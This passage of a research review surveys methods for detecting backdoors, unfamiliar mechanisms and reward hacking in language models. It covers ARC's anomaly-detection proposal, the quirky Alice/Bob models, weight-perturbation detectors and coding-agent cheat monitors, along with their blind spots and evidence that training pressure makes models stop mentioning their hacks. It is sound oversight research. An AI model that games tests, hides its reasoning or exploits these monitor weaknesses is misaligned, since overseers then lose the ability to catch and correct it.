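Reversing the swap would help close this gap. In the example with Mary and John, researchers would take the value "second" from a verified sentence and insert it into the new run. If the answer changed from "Mary" to "John", the original answer depended on the position variable. If it stayed "Mary", another mechanism was enough to produce it. This needs only a few extra passes, and neither study reports doing it for each new answer.

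In the indirect object task, it is therefore reasonable to infer from the mechanism's presence that the answer is reliable, because the variable almost determines the answer and the results under changed conditions are strong. The inference is much weaker for multiple-choice questions and code verdicts, where the variable mostly records the model's chosen answer. In every task, the inference also depends on earlier steps having set the variable correctly.

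### An experiment with known routes

Validating either check as a route monitor would require answers whose route is known independently of the check. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way to label such answers. It counts a response to a hinted question as a shortcut if the model gets the question right with the hint and wrong without it. A single comparison gives an unreliable label, as in the earlier hint experiments. The rule also misses shortcuts on questions the model could have solved without the hint.

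Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, varied a detail that could not affect the right answer. In one problem, which was to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, the detail was the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 J for all four floor areas, but the probability it gave that answer was about 2.8 times higher for the smallest area than for the largest. The researchers counted a problem as sensitive if the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. A probe predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760, and still reached 0.738 after they removed what a correctness probe could explain. This design gives a label that does not depend on whether the answer is right, although sensitivity to a detail does not identify a mechanism.

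The indirect object task could use a similar design. Researchers would train a model on sentences in which certain pairs of names always have the same answer, which might be "Mary" for Mary and John. The model could then either recall the answer or use the position. To label which mechanism produced the answer "Mary" when John is the giver, they would change the giver to Mary. A model that used the position would switch to "John", while one that relied on memory would still output "Mary". They could confirm the labels by disabling the parts responsible for each mechanism, as the Darmstadt team did in its two-rule transformers.

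The test set would need right and wrong answers from both routes. Researchers would then measure how well the check separates the routes among right answers alone, and again among wrong answers alone, so that the check could not succeed by detecting mistakes. They would also need control pairs that the model had seen equally often with either answer, since the check might otherwise recognise familiar names. They should test output confidence in the same way. In the physics study, a classifier based on the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, close to the probe's 0.760, without using the model's internal activations.

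Most of the 2026 follow-ups still score correctness. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used the margin between a circuit's preferred answer and the alternative to predict the full model's errors. The median AUROC was 0.894 for circuits made more compact by further training and 0.645 for ordinary circuits of the same size. The paper left out the indirect object task because the models made too few errors on it to score. Labelling each answer with the mechanism that produced it would remove that obstacle, since a model that makes no errors may still reach its answers in more than one way.

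## Flagging answers produced by unfamiliar mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a trusted set of inputs, on which the overseer assumes the model behaves as intended, and a way to tell whether a new answer was produced in the same way as the answers on that set. It doesn't need an algorithm for the task, as the checks that Huang and colleagues proposed do. Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about a situation that people cannot check.

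### The diamond and the cameras

The main example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras pointed at it. An AI system predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour, and its owners use the predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. A plan may do well because the diamond stays in the vault, or because somebody tampers with the cameras or swaps the diamond for a fake, and the predicted pictures can be the same in all these cases.

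The proposed solution has three steps:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Explain, from the model's weights, why it predicts a diamond in those situations.
3. For each new plan, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Between two frames of video, a robber might replace the diamond with a fake that reflects light in the same way. The picture would stay the same, but the explanation would no longer apply because the arrangement of atoms had changed, and this would be true even if nobody had thought of the trick in advance.

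In the general version, f(x) is a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears. On the trusted set, f varies around its average E[f]. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on the trusted set. An unusual input can therefore be normal in this sense, if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input can be an anomaly.

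A simpler approach would be to flag any input whose activations look unlike those on the trusted set. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, gave two reasons why this may not be enough. The approach treats all directions in the activations as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that appear only in combinations of activations, such as the product of three activations. ARC hoped to find the features that explain why the model does well on the trusted set, then test whether those features also predict its success on the new input.

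Christiano acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". He suggested that other researchers start with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. Researchers who insert a backdoor know which answers it produced, so they can score a detector on whether it identifies those answers as coming from a different mechanism. Christiano also listed natural cases that would be closer to the real problem. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't have the answer, or because the model is portraying a character who wouldn't know it.

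### One test, two reasons to pass

The approach fails if two mechanisms can produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for such a case in number theory.

Fermat's primality test takes a number n, picks a random smaller number a, and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Prime numbers always pass. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

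Primes and Carmichael numbers meet the same condition in different ways. If no prime divides n twice, then aⁿ ≡ a (mod n) holds for every a when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p of n. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 equals n − 1. The Carmichael number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and it meets the condition because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

Carmichael numbers are so rare that a random search would almost never find one. But suppose someone uses an AI system to find a large number that passes the test and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for plans in which the diamond appears safe may find one that involves tampering, if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond.

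The example is almost a case of two mechanisms that no efficient test can distinguish, but the Rabin–Miller test, among others, can distinguish them. It halves the exponent repeatedly. With a = 2, the remainders for 561 are 1 for 2⁵⁶⁰, 1 for 2²⁸⁰ and 67 for 2¹⁴⁰. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560, so 561 is not prime. The Alignment Research Center knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms lead to the same output and no efficient method can distinguish them.

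The worry is that training could produce a model that contains a weaker test, like Fermat's test for primes, with no automatic way to get from there to a stronger one. People used Fermat's test for a long time before they had a reliable alternative. Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, interpretability will not solve the problem either, because understanding a model cannot produce an efficient test where none exists. His fallback options include making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task, and arguing that a system capable of deliberate tampering must contain some detectable sign of it.

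### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. When the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, the model answers correctly. When the name is "Bob", it follows a fallible rule:

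- For sums, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he says that 12 + 14 = 36 is true.
- For reviews, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.
- For cities, he says that a city is in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, when he should use the latitude.

Bob is often right, since most positive reviews do contain positive words.

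The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict her answers, and recorded the outputs of all the probes for each question. For a new question with outputs x, the anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average over the trusted questions and Σ describes how the outputs usually vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted questions vary little. The test was to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so that difficulty alone would not reveal Bob.

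The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 sets of questions. Scores were lower for capitals (0.69 to 0.90, depending on the kind of probe), authors (0.72 to 0.88) and SciQ, a set of science questions (0.72 to 0.83). On these sets, the models' behavior differed less between Alice and Bob.

However, EleutherAI, the research group behind the models, later pointed out that a detector could score perfectly by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names that call for accurate answers and 16 that call for Bob's rule. The trusted set contained four of the accurate names, and the test questions used only names outside it. With this change, detection in Mistral 7B was as hard as before or harder on every task except modular addition, which is addition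 that keeps only the remainder after division.

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some measured how far a question's activations were from the trusted activations, or from only the nearest ones. Others estimated how much each attention head affected the answer and looked for unusual patterns in these effects. The table gives the average and best AUROC across the detectors.

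| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic but poorly for many of the other tasks, and no detector was effective on every task and model. Problems with the tests explain some of the failures. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for the science questions, so there was little to detect. Those questions also had an extreme, unintended shift in their answers: over 99% of the easy ones were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false". But Llama did learn to answer as Bob on city populations and reviews, and the detectors still did little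 better than chance on average.

Combining detectors may help less than an overseer would hope. Two detectors based on activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed together. The correlation between an activation detector and one based on the effects of attention heads was only 0.60, but simply joining the two kinds of data did not improve the results. Detectors did better when they were given a collection of unlabelled test questions as well as the trusted set. The best average for Mistral was then 0.936, compared with 0.852 when the detector had to judge each question as it arrived, as it would if an overseer had to approve each action before it happened.

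Researchers scored the checks for a known mechanism by whether answers were right, a weakness these experiments avoid. Johnston and colleagues also scored their detectors on only the questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. One of the best detectors for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.860 on those questions and 0.836 on the ones where the answers differ, so it could not have been detecting only mistakes.

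The detection may still have depended on something other than the mechanism. On modular addition, Mistral's behaviour hardly changed between the two groups of names, yet the detectors separated the groups well. They were probably detecting the kind of name in the prompt, which the model had learned to represent even where it made little use of it.

### Perturbing the weights

A detector that reads activations can be defeated by somebody who sets out to do so, which is one reason to look for a different kind of signal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose one that comes from the weights. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a small change to the weights should affect both in a similar way. The method tests this as follows:

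1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model. The changes are random, but the procedure keeps the weights close to the originals and favours copies that still do well on normal data.
2. For each copy, measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss is high when the copy finds the original model's answer improbable.
3. Calculate how closely the loss on the new input rises and falls with the loss on each trusted example.
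4. Average these correlations, and flag the new answer if the result is low.

The score is

score(x) = (1/n) Σ corr(loss on trusted example i, loss on x)

where n is the number of trusted examples and each correlation runs over the altered copies. The method uses the original model's answer, so nobody needs to know the right one.

An invented example with four copies shows the calculation.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
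|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New answer A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| New answer B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Answers A and B have the same average loss, but only A's loss rises and falls with the trusted example's. The real method used 1,000 copies for language models and 2,000 for image models.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why a hidden mechanism should stand out. Changing a model's weights in some directions, called sharp directions, quickly damages its answers on trusted data, while changing them in flat directions barely affects those answers. A backdoor that depended on sharp directions would interfere with normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor that stays hidden must therefore depend mainly on flat directions.

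For small changes, the covariance between two losses, which is the correlation before scaling, is approximately

g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(x)

Here g(z) and g(x) are the gradients of the loss on the trusted example and on the new input, and each points in the direction that raises that loss fastest. H measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, β and γ are settings of the sampling procedure, and I is the identity matrix. If g(z) lies entirely in sharp directions and g(x) entirely in flat ones, the result is zero.

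Real gradients are less neatly separated. Keenan and colleagues examined a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate H in full. With the directions ordered from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 contained 90% of the gradient for normal images, while it took the first 1,605 to contain the same share for images with the backdoor trigger. The researchers also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for the method to work. It was 1.15 in this network, so the theory held, but narrowly, and they have not confirmed it in large networks. The approximation also assumes a mathematical regularity that real networks lack, and the researchers offer it as intuition.

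### How well it detected backdoors

The tests on images used 25 combinations of a backdoor and a set of pictures. Keenan and colleagues compared methods by their defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. One that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points gets (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version of the method that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competitor. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, so both did little better than no defence. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest rating, which an overseer could not choose without labelled examples of the backdoor.

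On language models, the AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all eight tests. In the hardest test, the model misbehaved if a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 on this test, while the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.761. The method also scored 1.000 on a model designed to evade such detectors.

These scores are weaker evidence that the method can detect different routes to the same answer. In all eight language tests, the backdoor made the model output one fixed hostile phrase, which anybody could recognise without looking inside the model. The quirky models are a better test, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues gave a version of their method that compares all the test questions at once a trusted set of Alice's sums, and it separated Bob's perfectly. But the test used the original two names,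 and ordinary detectors already did well on arithmetic. Results for reviews and city populations, where those detectors failed, would be more informative, but the paper does not give any.

The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per answer on Llama 3.1 8B with a high-end processor. On a 2-billion-parameter model, it took 12 seconds, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first, then using their method on any answers it flags as suspicious.

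### What the trusted set has to contain

All these detectors define "normal" by the trusted set. This is a problem when a model has many mechanisms, because a detector will flag a harmless mechanism that is missing from the set and accept a harmful one that is in it. In an interview, Filan (2023) and Mark Xu of ARC treated how to relate mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the core problems of the approach.

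The argument about flat directions applies to harmless mechanisms too. Suppose a model has a set of neurons that it uses only for sums with two equal numbers, and the trusted set contains no such sums. Changing those neurons' weights would not affect any trusted answer, so these changes are flat directions by definition. A correct answer to 48 + 48 could then look much like one produced by a backdoor. In one of Keenan and colleagues' image experiments, photographs of house numbers, which the model had never learned to classify, formed their own clusters just as the backdoor images did. The method detects that a mechanism is unfamiliar, but an overseer has to find out separately whether that matters.

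Including a few examples of the rare mechanism might not be enough, because the score is an average. Imagine a trusted set of 250 answers, five of which use the rare mechanism. Suppose that answers correlate at 0.9 if they share a mechanism and at 0.1 if they do not. A new answer from the common mechanism scores

(245 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 250 ≈ 0.88

and one from the rare mechanism scores

(5 × 0.9 + 245 × 0.1) / 250 ≈ 0.12

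Using only the closest match would raise the rare answer's score to 0.9. But a single bad example in the trusted set would then prevent every later answer of the same kind from being flagged.

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector after adding bad examples to the set, using images with the same backdoor trigger that the detector was meant to catch. The table gives the AUROC for the plain average and for a version that averages within each class of image, such as aeroplanes or cats, and keeps the highest result.

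| Share of trusted images with the trigger | Plain average | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

The version that looks for the best-matching class performed better at first but declined more as contamination increased. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference to either version, so a bad mechanism in the trusted set mostly keeps only that same mechanism from being flagged. This is fairly reassuring for small accidents, but less so for a systematic mistake, such as a shortcut that produced a third of the trusted set's answers without the people who assembled it noticing.

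Christiano's 2022 proposal deals with both sides of the problem through a single number, ε, which is the largest share of the trusted behaviour that could come from bad mechanisms. Any group of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour could be the complete set of good ones. For a new answer, the detector finds the group that explains it worst:

score(x) = the smallest share of the effect on x that any such group explains

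Suppose four mechanisms produce 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of the trusted answers, and ε is 2%. A group can leave out only the 1% mechanism, since a group that left out any other would explain too few of the answers. Answers from the 1% mechanism therefore score 0, and answers from the other three score 1. If the overseer is less sure that the trusted set is clean and raises ε to 10%, groups can also leave out the 9% mechanism, so the detector flags its answers too. Raising ε to tolerate more contamination thus makes the detector reject more of the rare mechanisms, whether or not they are harmful.

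The Alignment Research Center gives an extreme example of this. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, the detector cannot distinguish any of them from tampering, and every answer looks suspicious. Christiano considered such false alarms manageable, because the overseer could make ε smaller or ask the AI system for plans that use the normal mechanisms in about their normal proportions.

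The findings on addition show that it is hard to decide which mechanisms count as unfamiliar. Llama3-8B adds numbers with many narrow heuristics, and a new addition problem can activate a combination of them that no trusted problem did. A detector that treats each heuristic as a mechanism would classify the new problem as familiar, while one that treats each combination as a mechanism would classify most problems as new. Christiano's method requires explanations that break up into separate terms, as a sum does, because if a detector could divide the cases arbitrarily, there would always be a reason to reject an answer. But he doesn't say how large the terms should be, and the evidence from circuits suggests that the structure of networks doesn't make the right size obvious.

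### Objections and replies

The Alignment Research Center itself raised a serious objection, that anomaly detection may, in Christiano's words, "work too well". Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted situations, but in a new one a robber tries and the AI system stops the robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

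Christiano's suggested remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate normally agree because both respond to the diamond, even after a clever defence. A robber who tampers has to fool each sensor, and they then agree without the diamond being there. The detector would therefore check whether the agreement has its usual common cause, the diamond, and ignore how the diamond came to still be there. Christiano thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC mostly set it aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

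*ARC's research agenda*, a critique of the programme, argues that there is "no conceptual handle" for separating harmful anomalies from honest responses to new situations, and no concrete algorithm for any version of the idea. It also argues that some of what a model learns has no deeper explanation. For example, a model learns that "Obama" follows "Barack" because it does in the training text, and a program that searches for explanations could waste time on such facts.

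The critique's other objection concerns a model that behaves well only because good behaviour serves its own hidden aim. When it misbehaves, it does so for the same reason, so there is no unfamiliar mechanism to detect. This is the most extreme form of the contaminated trusted set problem, since the bad mechanism would have produced every trusted answer. Christiano considered a similar case in 2022 and hoped that the two kinds of behaviour would still differ in what makes the answers vary. During training, the answers of a model that has settled on honesty vary with its beliefs about the world. Once it starts to deceive, they also vary with what it is trying to achieve. This hope is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a model with such an aim, and a model with a backdoor triggered by a tag in the prompt is a poor substitute.

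The objection about algorithms is now somewhat weaker, because Keenan and colleagues' method is concrete and works on several kinds of backdoor. But the method compares answers with trusted examples and does not produce the explanation that the original proposal called for, so it does not help distinguish a clever defence from tampering.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its own approach. In the discussion of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, a reader asked for a less ambitious programme focused on testing the assumptions behind such analyses, and the reply called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* later said that earlier public accounts leave out much of what is now central. The new plan is to monitor a model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve estimates of how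 the model will behave. In *Returning to ARC*, the returning executive director still describes the goal as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment, and calls it an ambitious bet.

The new work rests on what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the research, describes it as the conjecture that whatever people can estimate by running a model on random inputs, they should be able to estimate at least as well from the model's internal structure. ARC is developing the idea on small networks with random weights, which are far simpler than a language model. An estimate from internal structure describes a whole distribution of inputs. It could show that harmful behaviour is very rare, even too rare to turn up in testing, but an overseer would still need another method to decide whether the answer awaiting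 approval is one of the exceptions.

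## Shortcuts in generated code and the monitors that look for them

Anomaly detectors are hard to evaluate partly because nobody can tell from an answer such as "True" which mechanism produced it. Code is easier to judge because people can read it and run it on new inputs. When a language model writes a program that cheats on its tests, the cheating usually leaves traces in the program or the test file, so researchers can label individual responses without examining the model's internals.

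This kind of cheating is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from a grader without doing what the grader's designers wanted.

### One task and five submissions

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs and revises them after seeing test results. Suppose one has to write a program that counts the different numbers in a list. In the two tests it can see, "3 3 5" should give 2 and "1 2 3 4" should give 4. The overseer also has a hidden test, in which "5 3 5" should give 2.

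| What the agent submits | Visible tests | Hidden test | Shortcut attempted | Successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that counts the different numbers | Pass | Pass | No | No |
| A program that counts how often the number changes along the list, and adds 1 | Pass | Fail | No | No |
| A program that prints 2 if the list starts with 3, and otherwise prints 4 | Pass | Fail | Yes | Yes |
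| A faulty program, with one of the two visible tests deleted | Fail | Fail | Yes | No |
| A correct program that also stores the answers to the visible tests | Pass | Pass | Yes | No |

Counting changes from one number to the next is an honest mistake, since it works only when equal numbers are next to each other, whereas printing stored answers is cheating. Both programs get the same test results, so someone has to read the code to tell which is which.

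A shortcut in generated code is different from a shortcut inside the model, such as naming Sweden because a person's name sounds Swedish. A monitor that detects one kind may not detect the other.

### Labelling attempts and successes

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built monitors for such shortcuts and tested whether to train them on attempts or on successes. Qwen3-8B attempted competition programming problems in up to three rounds, with test results after each round. In one setting the agent could edit the test file, and in the other it could change only its program. GPT-5.4 then used the problem, the final files and the test results to judge whether the files contained a shortcut: tampering with tests, storing expected outputs, treating the visible inputs as special cases, or bypassing the evaluation.

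This gave two labels for each attempt at a problem:

ACT = 1 if the final files contain a shortcut, and 0 otherwise

OUTCOME = ACT × G

Here G is 1 if the submission passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. The deleted test and the unnecessary stored answers in the table therefore count for ACT but not for OUTCOME.

The dataset has 173,561 attempts. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of them, and the rest were automatically labeled negative because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. A human annotator, working with a language model's help, agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305. The disagreements included borderline cases. Two programs printed the same output every time, which looks like cheating but was correct for every possible input. In five other cases, the agent had edited the test file in a way that the annotator did not consider a shortcut.

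On the test problems, 333 of 2,478 shortcut attempts (13%) were successful exploits when the agent could edit the tests, compared with 4,304 of 5,466 (79%) when it could not.

### What the monitor reads

The main monitor uses activations that the model computes anyway while it writes the code. For each token i, it joins the activations from layers 18 and 24 and calculates

u(i) = w · LN([h18(i); h24(i)]) + b

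where LN rescales the joined vector, and w and b are learned from labelled attempts. The monitor's score is the average of the eight highest values of u. A shortcut may occupy one line of a long program, and an average over all the tokens would dilute it. A version that did average over all the tokens scored slightly lower.

Jiang and colleagues compared shortcut and honest attempts at the same problem, then averaged the AUROC over 239 problems. A monitor therefore cannot score well just by recognising problems where cheating is likely. This avoids one of the difficulties in separating recall from reasoning, where the two groups of questions also differed in topic.

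They compared this monitor with three others. The first used 22 features of the finished files, such as how many tests had disappeared and whether expected outputs appeared in the program. The second, a self-report probe, ran the model again on the finished files, followed by the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", then read the activations at the end. The third and simplest asked Qwen3-8B whether the submission took a shortcut.

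### Training on successes teaches the wrong distinction

The table gives AUROCs for the setting with editable tests.

| Monitor | Trained and tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained and tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, eight highest tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Self-report probe | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
| Features of the files | 0.991 | 0.246 | 0.833 |

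The self-report probe's score of 0.149 is much worse than guessing. It usually ranked an attempted shortcut as less suspicious than honest work on the same problem. Training on successes treats failed attempts as negative examples, and most attempts in this setting failed.

Another possible explanation was that the monitors had seen few successful cases of tampering, because 97.6% of the successful exploits in the training data came from the setting where the agent could not edit the tests. Jiang and colleagues therefore retrained two of the monitors on only the attempts with editable tests. With 294 successful exploits as positive examples, a set of simple classifiers on activations scored 0.435 on attempts, and the self-report probe scored 0.177. With the same number of attempts from the same problems as positive examples, they scored 0.941 and 0.990, so the difference came from the label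 rather than the number of examples.

The monitors trained on successes could still separate successful cheats from honest programs that passed (AUROCs of 0.851 and 0.930), but not failed cheats from honest failures (0.471 and 0.158). An overseer who tested such a monitor only on successful cheats would think it worked well.

The choice matters less when most attempts succeed. With read-only tests, the monitor that uses the eight highest tokens scored 0.997 with either label.

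### How much the activations add

This table gives the results for monitors trained on attempts. The last column shows how many shortcuts each monitor caught when it flagged about 1% of honest attempts.

| Monitor | Extra time | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests | AUROC, all problems | Shortcuts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, eight highest tokens | 3 ms | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 92% |
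| Features of the files | 1 ms | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 75% |
| Activations and features combined | 8 ms | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 99% |
| Self-report probe | 31 ms | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B asked directly | 36 ms | 0.672 | 0.995 | 0.785 | 68% |

Using the files alone gives an AUROC of 0.985, so most of what the monitors detect is visible without looking inside the model. Some of the agreement with GPT-5.4 arises because it received the same comparison of the old and new tests that supplied many of the file features. Adding activations makes a larger difference at a strict threshold, where it raises the share of shortcuts caught from 75% to 99%.

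Activations are also available before the files are finished. The activation monitor scored 0.917 halfway through the final round and 0.949 after three quarters. After a tenth, it scored 0.887 with editable tests but 0.623 with read-only ones. Jiang and colleagues did not mark where in the text each shortcut began, so an early warning may have come after the agent had started writing the shortcut. Early warning has little value for an agent that writes code and then waits for approval, but it could matter more for one that runs commands as it goes.

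The instructions strongly encouraged cheating. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only setting they added that a program could recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. When the researchers removed this encouragement, the rate of shortcuts with read-only tests fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 shortcuts). The activation monitor still caught 73% of these and flagged 0.1% of the honest attempts. Shortcuts remained common (19.5%) when the agent could edit the tests. The monitor caught 82% of them and flagged 3% of the honest attempts, compared with 1% on the main test set at the same threshold.

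These results come mainly from one small model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating would be rarer in such models, so false alarms would be a bigger problem for a monitor.

### Labels that record which model wrote the response

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, March 2026) describes an earlier monitor that used a different kind of label. The researchers fine-tuned two variants each of a Qwen, a Llama and a Falcon model. The control variant was trained on ordinary instructions and answers, and the "hack" variant on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game an evaluation on otherwise harmless tasks, not only programming ones.

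The monitor works in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations in terms of more interpretable features, processes the activations for each token in the last four layers.
2. For each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the activations came from the hack variant and not from the control variant.
3. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and layers, and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

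Every response from the hack variant counts as a positive example in the classifier's training, even if the response is honest. The classifier can therefore succeed by recognising any lasting effect of the fine-tuning, such as a change in tone or in how the model represents instructions, without learning to distinguish responses that cheat from those that don't.

Wilhelm and colleagues also tested the monitor on held-out variants whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The average score generally rose with the share of hacking data. The monitor could be detecting cheating, if the variants trained on more hacking data cheated more, or it could be detecting exposure to the dataset. The researchers describe the score as a signal of "reward-hacking exposure".

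They did compare the monitor's decisions on answers with GPT-4o's judgements of whether each answer gamed the evaluation. The F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixed variants and from 0.78 to 0.96 for the full hack variants. This is better evidence, but recognising the variant could produce similar numbers. Suppose that GPT-4o judges 80% of a variant's answers to be hacks. A monitor that flagged every answer from that variant would catch all the hacks, and 80% of its flags would be right, so its F1 score would be

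2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

The paper does not report how often each variant hacked, so readers cannot tell how much the monitor improved on this. The control variants' perfect score of 1.000 is also hard to interpret, because the monitor has no hacks to catch in a variant that never hacks.

A fairer test would compare one variant's honest and cheating responses to the same prompt, much as Jiang and colleagues compared one model's attempts at the same problem. If the monitor's scores did not differ between the two kinds of response, it would have learned to recognise the variant. A company could still use it to check whether a fine-tuned model had learned bad behaviour, but an overseer could not use it to decide which response to reject.

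### Reading the model's reasoning instead

An overseer might not need to read an agent's activations if the agent writes down what it is doing. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a language model monitoring a coding agent could be far more effective at catching reward hacking if it read the agent's reasoning than if it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the agent, as when they used GPT-4o to monitor models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

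This only works while the agent mentions its shortcuts. Google analysed a small training run in which such mentions became less common, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three measurements, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

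| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% and 26% changes are relative to the start of training. The 61% is a change in vocabulary, so it does not mean that the model took, or even openly discussed, 61% fewer shortcuts. The last row is a share of the hacks, not of all the model's responses.

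A rough calculation shows how different these quantities are. Suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rises by 26% along with the features associated with hacking. At the start, it would mention about 89 and leave 11 unmentioned. At the end, it would take 126, mention 80 and leave 46 unmentioned. The number mentioned would fall by only about 10%, while the number unmentioned would quadruple. The vocabulary could fall much further if the model wrote less about each shortcut it took, or about those it considered and rejected.

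A perfect reader of the reasoning would catch only the shortcuts mentioned there, so its catch rate would fall from 88.8% to 63.6%. Someone who only counted hacking-related terms would conclude that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall.

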